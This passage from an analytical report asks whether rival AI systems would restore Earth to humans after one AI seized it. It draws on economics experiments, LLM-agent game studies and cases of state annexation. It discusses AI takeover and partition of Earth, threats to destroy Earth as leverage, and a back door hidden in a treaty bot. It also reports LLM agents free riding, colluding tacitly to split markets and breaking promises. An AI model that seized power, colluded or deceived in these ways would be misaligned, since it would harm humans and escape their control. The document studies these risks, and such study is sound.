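For systems that do care a little, the effect could be the opposite. Without binding agreements, an enforcer needs a stake of more than 0.5 units to prefer restoration, enough to cover 0.3 for the fight and 0.2 for its share of Earth. If all five systems could make a binding agreement to leave Earth to humans, there would be no fight, and a direct stake of just over 0.2 units each would be enough. They could also trade. If B valued human ownership of Earth at 1.5 units and the others didn't care, B could give each of the other four slightly more than 0.2 units in exchange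 for its claim. Including its own 0.2-unit share, B would give up just over 1 unit to gain 1.5. A merged successor that weighed the same goals equally would reach the same result without any transfers.

Whether better coordination helps humans depends largely on whether the AI systems' total concern for them outweighs what Earth is worth to those systems. If it does, binding agreements let the systems act on that concern. Otherwise, the agreements help them keep Earth. A could also use the ability to commit against a system like B, by binding itself to destroy Earth unless B gave it more. The result might then depend on which system committed first.

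Assadi doubts that any of these methods would work well enough to end coordination problems. He describes modern AI systems, which are neural networks, as opaque even to themselves and more like brains than like programs whose behavior anyone can verify. Showing another system one's network might help somewhat, but he isn't sure that this gives AI systems a clear advantage over humans, whose brains can also be scanned. One party could hide a back door in a treaty bot while it is being built, and less sophisticated parties might be unable to inspect the bot. He also mentions *acausal* coordination, in which systems cooperate without any contact by reasoning about each other's decisions, but is unsure how much it matters.

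If he is right, AI systems will still have to judge each other mainly by past behavior, and they will learn something about a defector from its seizure of Earth. They would therefore still have a stake in the precedent, but they could also still free ride on others' enforcement. His doubts are strongest for today's systems. AI systems that wanted binding agreements could try to design successors that were easier to verify, though nobody knows how well they would succeed.

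Partial success might be the most dangerous outcome for humans. If only the most capable systems could check a treaty bot, they could make a binding treaty among themselves and exclude everyone who had to take the bot on trust. The treaty would then protect the systems whose help is most needed for restoration.

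## Laboratory experiments with people

The models take each enforcer's motives as given. Experiments can show how often people give something up to right a wrong done to someone else, and what makes them more or less willing. Nearly all the experiments below used students playing anonymously for small sums.

### Punishing a wrong done to somebody else

In 2004, the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher gave one player 100 points and the option to pass up to half of them to a second player, who had none. A third player had 50 points and could spend them to fine the first. Each point spent took three points from the first player and gave nothing to anyone. The players met only once, so a third player who cared only about money would have spent nothing.

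The third players had to say in advance how they would respond to each possible gift. About 60% of the 22 were willing to fine a first player who shared less than half. The average fine for keeping everything was 42 points. That left the first player with 58 points, slightly more than the 50 from an equal split.

Victims punish more harshly than outsiders. In another version, with 92 people, recipients could fine either the player who had shortchanged them or a player who had shortchanged someone in another group. For every 10 points a gift fell short of half, victims took about 14 points from the person responsible, while outsiders took about 6. Being selfish therefore lost money when victims did the punishing, but was still profitable when outsiders did. The pattern was similar when 94 people played a game in which each could gain 10 points by cheating a partner. Partners took an average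 of 25 points from a cheat, and outsiders took 9 from someone who had cheated an honest partner. Outsiders were nearly as likely as partners to punish (59% against 67%), but they spent much less on it.

The enforcers are outsiders to whatever A does to humans, so the lower figures are the relevant ones unless the enforcers come to see the seizure as an attack on themselves. But Carpenter and Matthews note in *Norm Enforcement* that outsiders may have failed to deter selfishness in these experiments simply because each culprit faced only one outsider. The outsiders also could not return anything to the victim, so the experiments tested punishment but did not test restoration.

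### More potential punishers

*Group Size Effect and Over-Punishment in the Case of Third Party Enforcement* (Kamei, 2018) varied the number of outsiders in the same cheating game. Each of 144 people decided how much to spend on fines as the only outsider and as one of two, four or ten. They did not know what the other outsiders would spend. The table shows how they punished a player who gained 10 points by cheating an honest partner.

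| Outsiders | Share willing to fine | Points each spent | Points all spent together | Points the cheat lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 4.1 | 4.1 | 12 |
| 2 | 56% | 3.1 | 6.2 | 18 |
| 4 | 61% | 3.6 | 14.3 | 43 |
| 10 | 56% | 2.7 | 27.2 | 82 |

With ten outsiders, each spent about a third less than a lone outsider, but together they spent more than six times as much. The share of players who treated their partners honestly rose from 48% with one outsider to 71% with ten. The main problem in the largest groups was too much punishment. A cheat had only 55 points to lose. Even an honest player with an honest partner lost about 23 of 45 points, because a minority of outsiders also fined honest players.

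This result supports collective enforcement less than it appears to, because the outsiders had little to free ride on. They gained nothing when somebody else punished a cheat, except perhaps the satisfaction of seeing it done. The AI enforcers would all benefit from a weaker A, so unlike Kamei's outsiders, each would have a reason to leave the work to others. His result is therefore better evidence about the direct stake than about the other two.

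In a second experiment, with 48 people, outsiders who expected the others to spend more also spent more themselves. Kamei suggests that they cared about ending up level with the other punishers. An enforcer that behaved the same way would do what it expected the others to do, whether that was joining a fight or staying out, so this habit could help or hurt.

Deterrence seems to depend more on the number of separate decisions than on the number of people. Kamei (2017), *Altruistic Norm Enforcement and Decision-Making Format in a Dilemma*, found that two outsiders who chose fines independently could deter cheating, but a pair who chose one fine together deterred it no better than a single outsider.

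Although fines from different people can add up, some wrongs need only one punisher. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) studied this case, known as the volunteer's dilemma, in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*. In an earlier experiment with 120 people, described in *Replication data*, cooperation survived despite the dilemma. Groups did best when one member could punish more cheaply than the rest. Without discussing it, they left the punishing to that member, who often did it even at a net loss. AI enforcers of unequal strength might find a volunteer in the same way, although the strongest may also have the least reason to fear being the next victim.

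Resistance is less reliable when it takes a combined effort. Ackert, Gillette and Rider (2011), in *Cooperating to Resist Coercion*, put 75 students in groups of five and gave each 25 francs, worth $5. In every round, one member demanded the same payment from each of the other four. They could refuse by paying into a common fund, but if the fund fell short of a threshold, they lost their contributions and still had to meet the demand. They defeated 56% of demands when the threshold was 13 francs and 33% when it was 29.

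Some of those demands were too small to be worth resisting. With the lower threshold, the four defeated nearly every demand above 10 francs and hardly any below 3. The people making the demands seem to have understood this, since they typically demanded 8 francs with the lower threshold and 10 with the higher one. This is some evidence that a defector taking Earth in small pieces would be dangerous. Free riding may also be a problem, because the four failed quite often even though all of them were victims.

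### Robbing one person and bribing another

The closest laboratory parallel to restoration is the game of the ruler who buys consent, because successful resistance there gives the victim most of the loss back. Cason and Mui analyzed data from 522 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. They played in groups of three, and the instructions avoided words such as "robbery" and "resist". These were the payoffs when the leader robbed one responder and shared the proceeds with the other:

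| | Leader | Victim | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robbery | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Robbery, nobody resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Only the victim resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Only the beneficiary resists | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The beneficiary has to give up two units so that the victim can recover five. The leader gains two units from a successful robbery and loses six from a failed one, so the leader gains on average from attempting one if the chance that both resist is below 25%.

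In some sessions, the players met new partners every round, which comes close to playing only once. In others, a group stayed together for 50 rounds, for 8 rounds, or until a roll of an eight-sided die ended their play. The experimenters ran each of the four arrangements both with and without messages. In sessions with messages, each responder saw what the leader had done and could then privately tell the other responder whether they intended to resist, but the messages were not binding. The table leaves out the first 20 rounds, when people were still learning.

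| | Leader robs, no messages | Leader robs, with messages | Both resist, no messages | Both resist, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners every round | 93% | 75% | 7% | 15% |
| Same group for 50 rounds | 67% | 44% | 14% | 22% |
| Same group for 8 rounds | 80% | 60% | 8% | 16% |
| Same group until the die ends it | 88% | 53% | 10% | 27% |

The first row best matches a defector that can take the whole of Earth only once, and its results are discouraging. Leaders robbed somebody in more than nine rounds out of ten, and the two responders stopped them about one time in fourteen. Across all the arrangements, beneficiaries resisted only about 10 to 30% of the time, compared with about 30 to 60% for victims.

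People resisted far more when the leader robbed both responders than when the leader robbed only one. In the first ten rounds, both responders resisted 69% of the robberies that targeted them both, and leaders soon learned to rob one and pay off the other. Similar students with the same power to stop the leader behaved very differently depending on whether they were among the victims. It is therefore especially important whether AI enforcers see the seizure of Earth as a robbery of outsiders or as the first attack on them all.

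Keeping the same group together for 50 rounds clearly reduced robbery, and keeping it together for 8 reduced it somewhat. Groups that could end at any time robbed about as much as strangers unless they could exchange messages. Messages between strangers reduced robbery about as much as repetition without messages, and the two together reduced it more than either alone.

The joint resistance figures understate the effect of repetition, because leaders who had met resistance often stopped robbing, and most of those who continued had victims who had given up. When messages were allowed, responders in the two kinds of group that lasted for less time jointly resisted 26 to 33% of robberies in the first three rounds, compared with 13% among strangers.

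Results also varied widely between sessions with identical rules. Among the six sessions where groups stayed together for 50 rounds and could send messages, leaders robbed in 10% to 94% of rounds, and responders jointly resisted 0% to 89% of the robberies. Resisting was worthwhile for people only if they expected others to resist too. Five AI systems would be one such group, so an average over many groups may be a poor guide to what they would do.

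#### The leader's revenge

Repetition also gives the leader time to retaliate. Cason and Mui looked at groups that played 8 rounds and had robberies in at least 6 of them. The leader switched to robbing the beneficiary in 8 of the 9 cases where only the beneficiary had resisted in the first round, and in 10 of the 13 where both had resisted.

Yet resistance by beneficiaries was also how most groups got rid of robbery. A beneficiary had resisted in 26 of the 30 groups that began with some robbery and ended without it. A beneficiary who spoke up for the victim might therefore end the robbery for the whole group or become the victim instead.

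To measure the effect of fear of the leader, the experimenters shuffled the responders' labels every round so the leader couldn't tell who had resisted. Beneficiaries then resisted 30% of robberies instead of 13%, and joint resistance rose from 8% to 25%. Fear of retaliation had hidden more than half of the beneficiaries' willingness to help.

An AI system that sends forces to Earth can't hide from A in this way. It might be able to hide that it was contributing to a fund or passing on information. If all the systems had already paid into a fund, A would also have no particular contributor to single out.

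#### Why the beneficiary's word mattered

Messages made little difference unless they came from the right person. Adding up Cason and Mui's figures for all four arrangements gives the following results:

| Who said they would resist | Robberies | Both then resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 2% |
| Only the beneficiary | 173 | 19% |
| Both | 571 | 59% |

A beneficiary's promise is more informative than a victim's, which reveals almost nothing because every victim wants the robbery to fail. A beneficiary who cares only about money ends up with 9 units if the robbery succeeds and 7 if it fails, so has nothing to gain by encouraging the victim to resist. A beneficiary who promises to help therefore probably dislikes the robbery enough to give up the bribe.

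Resisting is worthwhile for the victim if the chance of help is better than one in six, because a victim who resists alone loses one unit and one who resists with help gains five. A well-meaning beneficiary is more willing to act when the victim is likely to join. In the repeated games, messages predicted resistance better than the group's past behavior did.

Among AI enforcers, a promise to defend humans would be believable for the same reason if it came from a system that A had offered a share of Earth. It would be less believable from a system that wanted A gone and hoped others would do the fighting, because it could gain by drawing two others into the fight and then staying out. Responders in the experiment had no such temptation, because nothing could happen without both of them. Messages might therefore do more to overcome a partition than to overcome free riding.

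An AI system would probably deliberate more like an organization than like a student with a few seconds to choose, but it is unclear whether that would change much. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) replaced each player with a group that had to decide together, and found that the rates of robbery and resistance were the same and that messages still helped.

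### When punishers keep what they take

Punishment is much easier to organize when the punishers profit from it. Hugh-Jones and Perroni (2017), in *The logic of costly punishment reversed*, argue that a group can often seize an offender's property at a profit, which removes second-order free riding. But such a group can also profit from robbing people who have committed no offense.

In one experiment, 712 people at two British universities played 20 rounds of a game in groups of four. Each round had two stages. In the first, every player had 50 units and could put some into a common fund, which grew by 40% before the group shared it equally. In the second, every player had another 50 units and could name one other player as a target. If three players named the same person, that person lost all 50 units, each of the three gained 15, and the remaining 5 went to no one.

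The threat of robbery raised the average contribution to 26 units, compared with 12 in groups that had no second stage. A player who had contributed less than everyone else was more likely than not to be robbed, while those who had contributed more were almost never robbed. Robberies were also more common when there was a fund to contribute to, at about ten in 20 rounds compared with three without one, perhaps because a low contribution gave everyone an obvious target.

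Lowering the number of attackers needed for a robbery made things worse:

| Attackers needed | Average contribution | Robberies in 20 rounds | Chance per round of robbing someone who wasn't a lowest contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 55 | 65% |
| 2 | 28 | 16 | 12% |
| 3 | 28 | 8 | 1% |

When three people had to agree, they needed a reason they would all recognize, and a low contribution was the natural one. When anyone could rob anyone, contributing protected nobody, and people stopped doing it. For humans, a world in which any single AI system can take Earth resembles the top row, even if the AI systems are safe from one another.

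#### Choosing a minority instead

Hugh-Jones and Perroni also assigned every player a purple or green label at random. In some groups, one player had a different color from the other three. In the basic game, groups robbed these minority players no more often overall than other players, and used color only to choose between players who had tied for the lowest contribution.

Being in the minority mattered more under other conditions. Some groups first played ten rounds in which members could rob each other but had no common fund. In the next ten rounds, with the fund in place, they robbed minority players 22% of the time and majority players 2%. Where players met new partners every round, the figures were 20% and 7%. Where players saw only a distorted record of who had contributed what, there was no clear difference in how often the two were robbed, but minority players who were robbed raised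 their contributions less than majority players did. They may have concluded that contributing wouldn't protect them.

The result is partly reassuring because a visible difference alone didn't make people abandon a clear rule about conduct, even though following it gained them no more than robbing the minority would have. But the minority players could protect themselves by contributing, and humans without useful work to offer could not. Under a rule that punished whoever contributed least, they would be the target even if nobody was biased against humans.

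The historical evidence comes from the California Gold Rush, which began in 1849 in a territory with no police and hardly any working government. Miners met to divide the land into claims, and the majority enforced the rules. If a miner violated someone else's claim, others could take over his, so they could profit from punishing him. The system kept good order in many camps.

Camps with miners of several nationalities had more trouble. In 1849, Americans began digging at a site where Chileans had worked earlier. When the Chileans returned for the winter, the Americans met and banned foreigners from mining there. According to an Argentinian miner, 22 Americans visited the Chileans' camp, drank coffee with them and quietly removed their weapons. They then took the Chileans to a judge, who extorted 150 ounces of gold. The two sides later fought a battle, and the Americans hanged three of the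 Chileans they arrested. Each side had its own "judge" to make its actions look lawful.

A comparison of 25 early camps also found that those with a single ethnic group enforced property rights more successfully. Majorities in the mixed camps may have been robbing minorities, or people with different languages and customs may have found it harder to cooperate. Hugh-Jones and Perroni rely on histories written by others and don't separate the two explanations. Still, the Chilean case is close to the one humans have to fear, because the majority kept the law of property but held a proper meeting and rewrote it to exclude the people whose land it wanted.

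### How AI enforcers would differ

The people who paid to punish strangers gained nothing by it, so they must have cared about fairness or enjoyed punishing. An AI system without such motives wouldn't have spent any points on punishment, so these experiments overestimate how much enforcement to expect from indifferent systems. The motive also varies widely among people. Henrich and Henrich, in *Fairness Without Punishment*, ran similar games in two villages on Yasawa in Fiji and found the villagers much less willing to punish than American students. Most of the villagers accepted even an offer of nothing when they could have punished it by refusing.

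The victims in the laboratory were also the punishers' equals. A beneficiary could easily imagine being the victim, and in repeated games might soon become one. In Cason and Mui's game, the victim supplied half of the resistance. Humans would supply none, which makes enforcement less likely, but having four enforcers instead of one beneficiary makes it more likely. If each of the four independently resisted as often as the beneficiaries who feared retaliation (13%), at least two would resist about 8% of the time. If each resisted as often as the beneficiaries the leader couldn't identify (30%), at least two would resist about 35% of the time. The extra enforcers make up for the missing victim only if each is about as willing to resist as the students were.

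Small stakes probably made people more generous. A lone outsider in Kamei's experiment gave up about 70 pence to punish a cheat. Modest increases in payment usually don't change average behavior in such experiments, but we can infer little from that about what happens when helping means going to war. In the late version of the running example, an enforcer might have to give up 4 million units to restore something worth one unit. But nobody in the laboratory could lose everything because of a bad precedent. Higher stakes should make enforcers less willing to act for humans' sake and more willing to act if they feel threatened.

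Most of these games also had no equivalent of partition. In Cason and Mui's game, the beneficiary could take a bribe of one unit or help the victim, but couldn't bargain for a larger bribe. Two responders who defeated the leader couldn't keep the victim's property. AI enforcers could bargain for a larger share and keep what they recovered, so the experiments probably overstate the chance that a successful coalition would give Earth back. In Hugh-Jones and Perroni's game, by contrast, players kept what they took from offenders, and the rules gave them no way to return any of it.

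## Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have had AI agents play many of the same games the students played. Each player is a *language model*, an AI system trained on text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model is given a prompt with the rules and what has happened so far, and it replies with its move. Some are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

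### Punishing a wrong done to somebody else

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, compared 4,068 model agents with 1,017 people as outsiders to an unfair split. One player divided 30 points with another. The outsider had 10 points and could give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9 depending on the round, to wipe out the divider's earnings. All four models punished more often than people did, and having to give up many points generally deterred them less than it deterred people.

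People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models didn't punish an equal split, readily punished a 16–14 split, and punished a 20–10 split at about the same rate. Enforcers like that would make it hard for a defector to take Earth in small pieces, because the first piece would provoke them, but they might also start wars over minor violations.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave models 100 chances to pay to punish a player who had wronged them, and 100 chances to punish one who had wronged someone else.

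| Model | Punished a wrong to itself | Punished a wrong to somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79% | 100% |

Human victims punish more harshly than outsiders do, but all these models punished at least as often on behalf of others as for themselves. Reasoning models from OpenAI and Google punished less on others' behalf than the same companies' ordinary models, while those from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished more. So it isn't clear that more deliberation makes an AI less willing to enforce a rule.

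This looks encouraging for humans, since the enforcers would be outsiders to the seizure of Earth. But a model that gives up nine points loses nothing it could have used, unlike a student who gives up 70 pence. As in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments, each culprit also faced only one outsider, who couldn't return anything to the victim.

The prompt also had a large influence. Liu and colleagues found that asking agents to rate their emotions made them punish more, as it did with people. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), a character played by DeepSeek-V3 paid $5 to punish an $18–$12 split and cited its "high moral identity" as one reason.

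### Whether the other side is human

An experiment on sharing gives some idea of whether AI agents side with each other against humans. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, randomly sorted 64 agents into two groups. Each agent then divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 options. Option 7 was neutral, and lower numbers favored the first recipient. When the first recipient was from the agent's own group and the second from the other, the average choice was 4.7, 4.2 or 2.8, depending on the payoffs. When both were from the same group, it was close to 7.

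In another version, all 64 agents formed one group and were told in the prompt that everyone in the other group was human. The favoritism disappeared, and the average choice was between 6.7 and 7 for all three sets of payoffs.

The agents favored their own group over other AI agents but not over humans. This gives some support to Assadi's view that AI systems won't naturally form one bloc against humans. But one would also expect this result from models trained to treat people well. The prompts also described the agents as students at the same school, not as rivals with territory to gain. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents would give up more to punish harm to a human than to punish harm to an AI.

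### Choosing whether to have punishment

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds of a game. In each round, every agent chose to join either a group with sanctions or one without, and put some of its 20 tokens into that group's fund. The fund grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. One token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and one spent on a punishment took away three.

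If everyone joined the group with sanctions, contributed everything and spent nothing on sanctions, each would earn 52 tokens a round. If nobody contributed, each would earn 40. The table compares the models with people who had played a similar game. The last column shows how often agents contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Player | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
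|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | close to 0% by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | almost 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
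| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The reasoning models contributed less and were the only ones to free ride. When o1-mini joined the group without sanctions, its stated reasoning was that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff. The figures for o1-preview and the high-reasoning version of o3-mini are less certain because each played only one game.

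All the models preferred rewards to punishment, while people preferred punishment. Every member of a group ran the same model, so the models with no free riders may have had no reason to punish anyone. The o1 models had plenty of free riders, but many of those free riders were probably in the group without sanctions, where nobody could punish them.

A preference for giving rewards would cause a problem if it carried over to the defector case. The enforcers could reward A for leaving Earth, but that would give the next system a reason to seize something.

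Free riding also spreads in mixed groups. When Li and Shirado grouped two GPT-4o agents with two o1 agents, GPT-4o began by contributing 95% of the time and o1 20%. Over ten rounds, o1 contributed more and GPT-4o less, until the group contributed less than half the time overall. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents in these groups, but all-o1 groups earned less than a fifth as much as all-GPT-4o groups. The game had no punishment, so the GPT-4o agents could respond only by contributing less.

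The effect of group size seems to depend on the model. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), agents had to look up facts that their team needed. One model still looked them up 96% of the time in a team of ten, while Muse Spark 1.1 looked up and passed on fewer facts as the team grew.

### Punishing too much or too little

Early evidence on whether punishment helps AI agents was mixed. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), twelve agents took turns giving points to partners, who received twice what the giver gave up. The half with the most points survived to the next generation and passed their strategies on to newcomers. In some runs, agents could also give up points to destroy twice as many of a partner's.

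Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up richer when they could punish, although they did so in only about one encounter in 1,700. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished in one encounter in seven and ended up poorer. The option made little difference to GPT-4o agents. Claude's result is consistent with successful deterrence, since a threat that works rarely has to be carried out. But each model had only five runs, and Claude's results varied so much between them that luck may explain part of the gain.

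Most later experiments have produced results like Gemini's. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested small models that anyone can download. Four agents contributed to a common fund for ten rounds, and each could spend one point to take three from another player. In the typical model, at least one agent punished another in 97% of games. The option to punish raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most.

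One reason may be that agents punish the wrong players. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents at some model sizes punished those who had contributed more, although a larger model tended to punish low contributors. Unlike people, the agents also rarely retaliated against whoever had punished them. If A were equally passive, removing it would be much easier than the running example supposes. But an AI that had planned a seizure would probably have planned for the response too.

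Punishment can also be too mild to stop defectors. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents followed assigned strategies, some of which included punishment. Defectors took over by the second round of evolution when the experimenters left the size of the penalties to the language model, but cooperation won when the experimenters set high penalties, as it does in Boyd and Richerson's model.

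*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared fines with other ways of dealing with cheats. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents, instructed to care only about their own gains, traded goods for 200 rounds. Any agent could accept a partner's goods and deliver nothing. After round 50, the experimenters began adding traders that always cheated, until there were 16. The table shows how much the average honest trader gained.

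| Arrangement | First 50 rounds (no added cheats) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral mediator carries out trades for those who ask | 359 | 1,556 |
| Traders can cut ties with cheats | 339 | 1,352 |
| An automatic regulator fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
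| Complaints to a judge | 206 | 852 |
| Traders can pay to fine each other | 189 | 685 |

Ng and Shen blame the poor result of fines on free riding, with each trader leaving the fining to others. But if nobody had fined anyone, the traders who could fine should have done about as well as those with messages only. They gained 41% less in the first 50 rounds, before the experimenters had added any cheats. Honest traders fining one another would explain this better, and so would chance, since each arrangement was run only once.

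Cutting ties worked better than fining, perhaps because a trader who drops a cheat can deal with someone else. The enforcers could also cut ties with A, but A would still have Earth. Contracts and complaints to a judge at least compensated the victim, but honest traders did worse under both than with messages alone.

### Agreements and reputations

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games that tempt players to exploit one another. Each model had instructions to maximize its own points. When they played a game only once, the models almost always made the selfish choice, whether or not they were reasoning models.

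Four kinds of arrangement could in theory sustain full cooperation. The percentages below put universal selfishness at 0% and full cooperation at 100%.

| Arrangement | Cooperation achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners, with their recent record and their past partners' records | 23% |
| New partners, with only their own recent record | 32% |
| Same partners every round | 59% |
| A mediator that plays on behalf of those who ask | 70% |
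| Contracts that pay players according to what they do | 80% |

Reputation did worst, which matters because it resembles enforcement by outsiders, in that a player has to decide whether to treat someone worse for cheating a stranger. The models treated recent cheats badly, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. An AI system that behaved like this would give other AI systems little reason to protect their reputations by leaving Earth alone.

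Binding agreements worked much better. The players wrote the contracts themselves, and everyone affected by a contract could vote on it. If AI systems are good at making agreements but bad at informal enforcement, humans will depend heavily on being included in the agreement from the start, because the systems could also use that skill to divide Earth among themselves.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) concludes that leading models easily break public promises when it is in their own interest. So an AI enforcer's non-binding promise to join a fight over Earth may predict its behavior less well than the beneficiaries' promises predicted theirs in Cason and Mui's experiments.

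### Dividing a prize

AI agents can divide a market without discussing it. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, put two agents in charge of rival firms that could sell the same two products. Each firm could make one of the products a little more cheaply than its rival. The agents were told to maximize long-run profit and could not communicate.

In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up with one product to itself. Buyers got about 73% of the benefit they would have had from ordinary competition. Once a firm had left a market, it never went back, although it could have made a quick profit there. Lin and colleagues think the agents understood that the other firm would retaliate. The firms still divided the market when their production costs were 49 and 50, so they needed only a tiny difference to tell which product was "their own".

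Five AI systems might likewise divide Earth without a formal treaty if each already had a factory or a mine in a different region. The comparison is limited because there were only two firms and both ran the same model, which may have helped each predict the other. Also, not all six models Lin and colleagues tested left buyers worse off.

Agents treat a powerless party much better when the game explicitly presents that party to them. Li and Shirado also gave models a sum to share with a recipient who had no say. GPT-4o gave away half in 99% of trials. The reasoning models gave less, but even the lowest average among them, DeepSeek-R1's 28%, was about what people give. The buyers in Lin's markets were equally powerless, but they appeared only as demand for the products. Humans might therefore do better if AI systems had to negotiate about them explicitly than if humans were merely the inhabitants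 of useful land.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) notes that models may choose an even split because it is a focal point, rather than from a sense of fairness. In that case, the humans' share depends on who counts as a party. An even split of Earth gives humans a sixth if they count alongside the five AI systems, and nothing if they don't.

Agents that run the same model also find focal points easily. Bin Tareaf had 24 agents meet in pairs and propose one of ten names. With ten of the twelve models tested, the agents settled on a single name. This seems to be largely because they already leaned toward the same names. AI systems with similar training might agree just as quickly on who owns Earth, whichever answer their training inclined them toward.

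Less is known about larger groups in which some members could gang up on others, like the AI systems called Three, Four and Five. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) points out that most research on language models in strategic games has used only two players.

### How far the results carry over

Small changes in a prompt can reverse a result, so a figure such as "98% punish" describes a model's behavior under a particular prompt. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of two actions in the prompt, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. Asking another model to reason step by step cut its rate by 99 percentage points. GPT-4o contributed to the common fund 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's experiment but free rode about 80% of the time in a similar game in *CoopEval*, where it was instructed to maximize its own points.

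Some models also seem to repeat what they have read about human experiments instead of working out what to do. Bin Tareaf changed a well-known bargaining game so that a player who refused an offer received 40 points. To get the most points, a player should then have refused any offer below 40. Of the twelve models tested, only the one reasoning model did so consistently. Another model accepted every offer, even one of 10 points. These were small models, and more capable ones may follow the payoffs better. But the selfish behavior of the reasoning models suggests that following the payoffs wouldn't always be good for humans.

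Developers can change these dispositions through training. *Social Priors* (2026) compared models trained to be prosocial with models trained to be antisocial in a game where players send money and hope to get some back. The prosocial models still sent an average of $4.30 to a partner who had exploited them ten times, while the antisocial models sent almost nothing. A developer could presumably also train a model to defend humans, but a short game wouldn't show whether that disposition would last through years of competition.

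None of these agents had lasting goals or resources of its own, and none could seize or lose anything outside the game. The experiments are therefore better evidence that AI agents can behave in certain ways, such as dividing a market without communicating, than of how often powerful AI systems would.

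## What states did when a weak state was seized

Governments face a situation more like the enforcers' than students or today's AI agents do. They have armies and trade to lose, they expect to deal with one another for decades, and no higher authority can make them help a neighbor. When a strong state has taken over a weak one, other states have occasionally forced it out, sometimes taken a share for themselves, and quite often done nothing more than protest.

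### Restoration: Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and declared it part of Iraq within a week. The United Nations Security Council demanded that Iraq withdraw, then banned trade with it, and in November authorized the use of force. A coalition of more than 30 countries began bombing in January 1991 and drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February. Kuwait's ruling family returned, and a UN commission later took about $52 billion from Iraq's oil revenue to compensate the victims.

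Several enforcers had a lot at stake. Iraq and Kuwait together had about a fifth of the world's proven oil reserves. Saudi Arabia had about another quarter and now had Iraqi troops on its border, so its precedent stake was immediate. The United States, Western Europe and Japan had a large power stake, because one hostile government might control much of the oil they depended on.

The United States did most of the fighting, with more than 500,000 troops, but other governments covered about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion that the war cost it. The Gulf states gave roughly two-thirds of that money, and Germany and Japan, which sent no combat troops, gave most of the rest. In this case the largest enforcer bore most of the danger but only about a ninth of the expense, because the countries that stayed out of the fighting knew it would not happen without American troops and were willing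 to pay for them.

The United States also rewarded and punished governments individually. It canceled about $7 billion of Egypt's debt and cut off nearly all American aid to Yemen, which had voted against using force. These measures countered second-order free riding, but they required a country rich enough to use them.

Kuwait is the best evidence that strong states will restore a weak one, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. Iraq was far weaker than the country leading the coalition, while system A would be about as strong as each enforcer. The Soviet Union, which had armed Iraq for years, voted for the use of force. The Americans had little reason to keep Kuwait, because they could buy oil from its restored government. An AI system that wanted Earth's land and minerals for itself would have more reason to keep them.

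Oil had the opposite effect in East Timor, which Indonesia invaded in December 1975, days after the territory declared its independence from Portugal. The Security Council called on Indonesia to withdraw. Australia, the nearest country that could have helped, formally recognized the annexation in 1979, and in 1989 it signed a treaty with Indonesia to share the oil and gas under the sea between them. At least 100,000 Timorese died as a result of the occupation. Australia led the force sent to stop the violence in 1999, but only after the Timorese had voted for independence and Indonesia had agreed to admit the troops.

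### Partition: Poland

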